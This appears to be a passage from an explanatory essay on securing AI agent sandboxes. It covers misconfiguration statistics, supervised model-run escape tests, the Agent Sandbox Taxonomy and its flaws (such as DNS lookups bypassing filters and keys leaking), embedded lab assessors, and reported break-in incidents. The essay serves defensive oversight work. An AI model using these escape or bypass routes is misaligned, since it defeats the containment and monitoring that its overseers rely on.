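Some faults affect only a few sandboxes. If one launch in 1,000 starts with a wrong setting that leaves the sandbox open, and the office tests 50 launches, it has about a 5% chance of noticing (1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup>). If it then runs 5,000, it will almost certainly run at least one open sandbox. An automatic test at every launch would catch each of them before the agent starts, which is a good reason for Anthropic's rule about verifying the configuration every time.

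The builder of a sandbox tends to test the paths they had in mind when they wrote the rules, so someone else should repeat the inventory without seeing the builder's list and then compare the two. It also helps to name one person who must confirm that the tests passed. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, which can easily happen when each company can assume the other has checked.

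Anthropic also wants evaluators to have the model itself test the sandbox. The model studies the configuration and then tries to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Its instructions are to stop and report if it succeeds. This is an inexpensive way to get skilled attack testing, but failed attempts prove as little as a tiger team's do. By the rule of three, 100 failed attempts show only that the success rate is probably below 3%, and a 3% rate would mean about 150 escapes in 5,000 runs.

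### Scores for sandboxes

Most customers can't run such a check before they choose a product. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder argues that buyers need a way to tell good sandboxes from bad ones, and recommends the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a public scoring scheme from March 2026. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers, including files, network, credentials and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (the protected thing isn't in the sandbox at all). Under the scheme, data theft counts as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2.

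The scheme's supporter acknowledges several gaps. Nearly all the scores for the 26 products come from documentation, not from tests. The scheme has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as stopping the agent or replacing its keys. It gives credit for keeping logs but not for how soon a person learns that something is wrong.

A more serious objection is that the strength score measures the kind of mechanism, not whether the mechanism works. The scheme's examples of strength 4 include a small virtual machine and a proxy that keeps credentials outside. Docker Sandboxes had both, yet its keys could still go to the wrong address. The scheme also lets owners combine products and take the highest score on each layer, which is justified only if all the traffic passes through the stronger product. Even an excellent web filter can't stop name lookups that bypass it.

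The scores are still useful for ruling out products with no enforcement on some layer, and the seven layers are a reasonable start for an inventory. The scheme also comes with a program that tests an installed sandbox, and its results would be more useful to a buyer than the published scores.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

Outsiders can't test an AI company's internal sandboxes unless the company lets them in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent assessors work inside these companies with access similar to employees'. Nuclear power and banking already have on-site inspections. The assessors would examine how the company monitors its agents, whether the agents can get around their permissions and sandboxes, and whether the models behave as intended. The work would be continuous, with a detailed public report at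 least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that were merely embarrassing.

Companies have reasons to hesitate to work with assessors, who may see trade secrets, whose findings may lead to lawsuits, and who take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues propose supervision, limits on what assessors may take away, waiting periods before they can work for a competitor, agreed rules for publication, and standard contracts. These measures seem adequate to protect secrets and limit the demands on staff, but they do less to limit the company's power over the assessor. For example, METR's agreement to investigate the incidents at Anthropic gives it wide access to records and staff, but lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it.

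There have been two trials so far. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour in the July incident. They could not question the main model or examine the infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

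Neither trial tested whether a sandbox was closed, so they are only indirect evidence that assessors would find an open connection. When METR's employee was at Anthropic in March, nobody there knew of the January break-in, which had taken place in an environment that Irregular built, separate from the monitoring system under review. An assessor who examines only the company's own machines would miss a similar break-in, so the assignment should cover every place where the company's unreleased models run.

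Anthropic's discovery of that break-in is a better argument for outside review. Its own search had missed the records, and the company found them when it had to compile a set for someone else to read.
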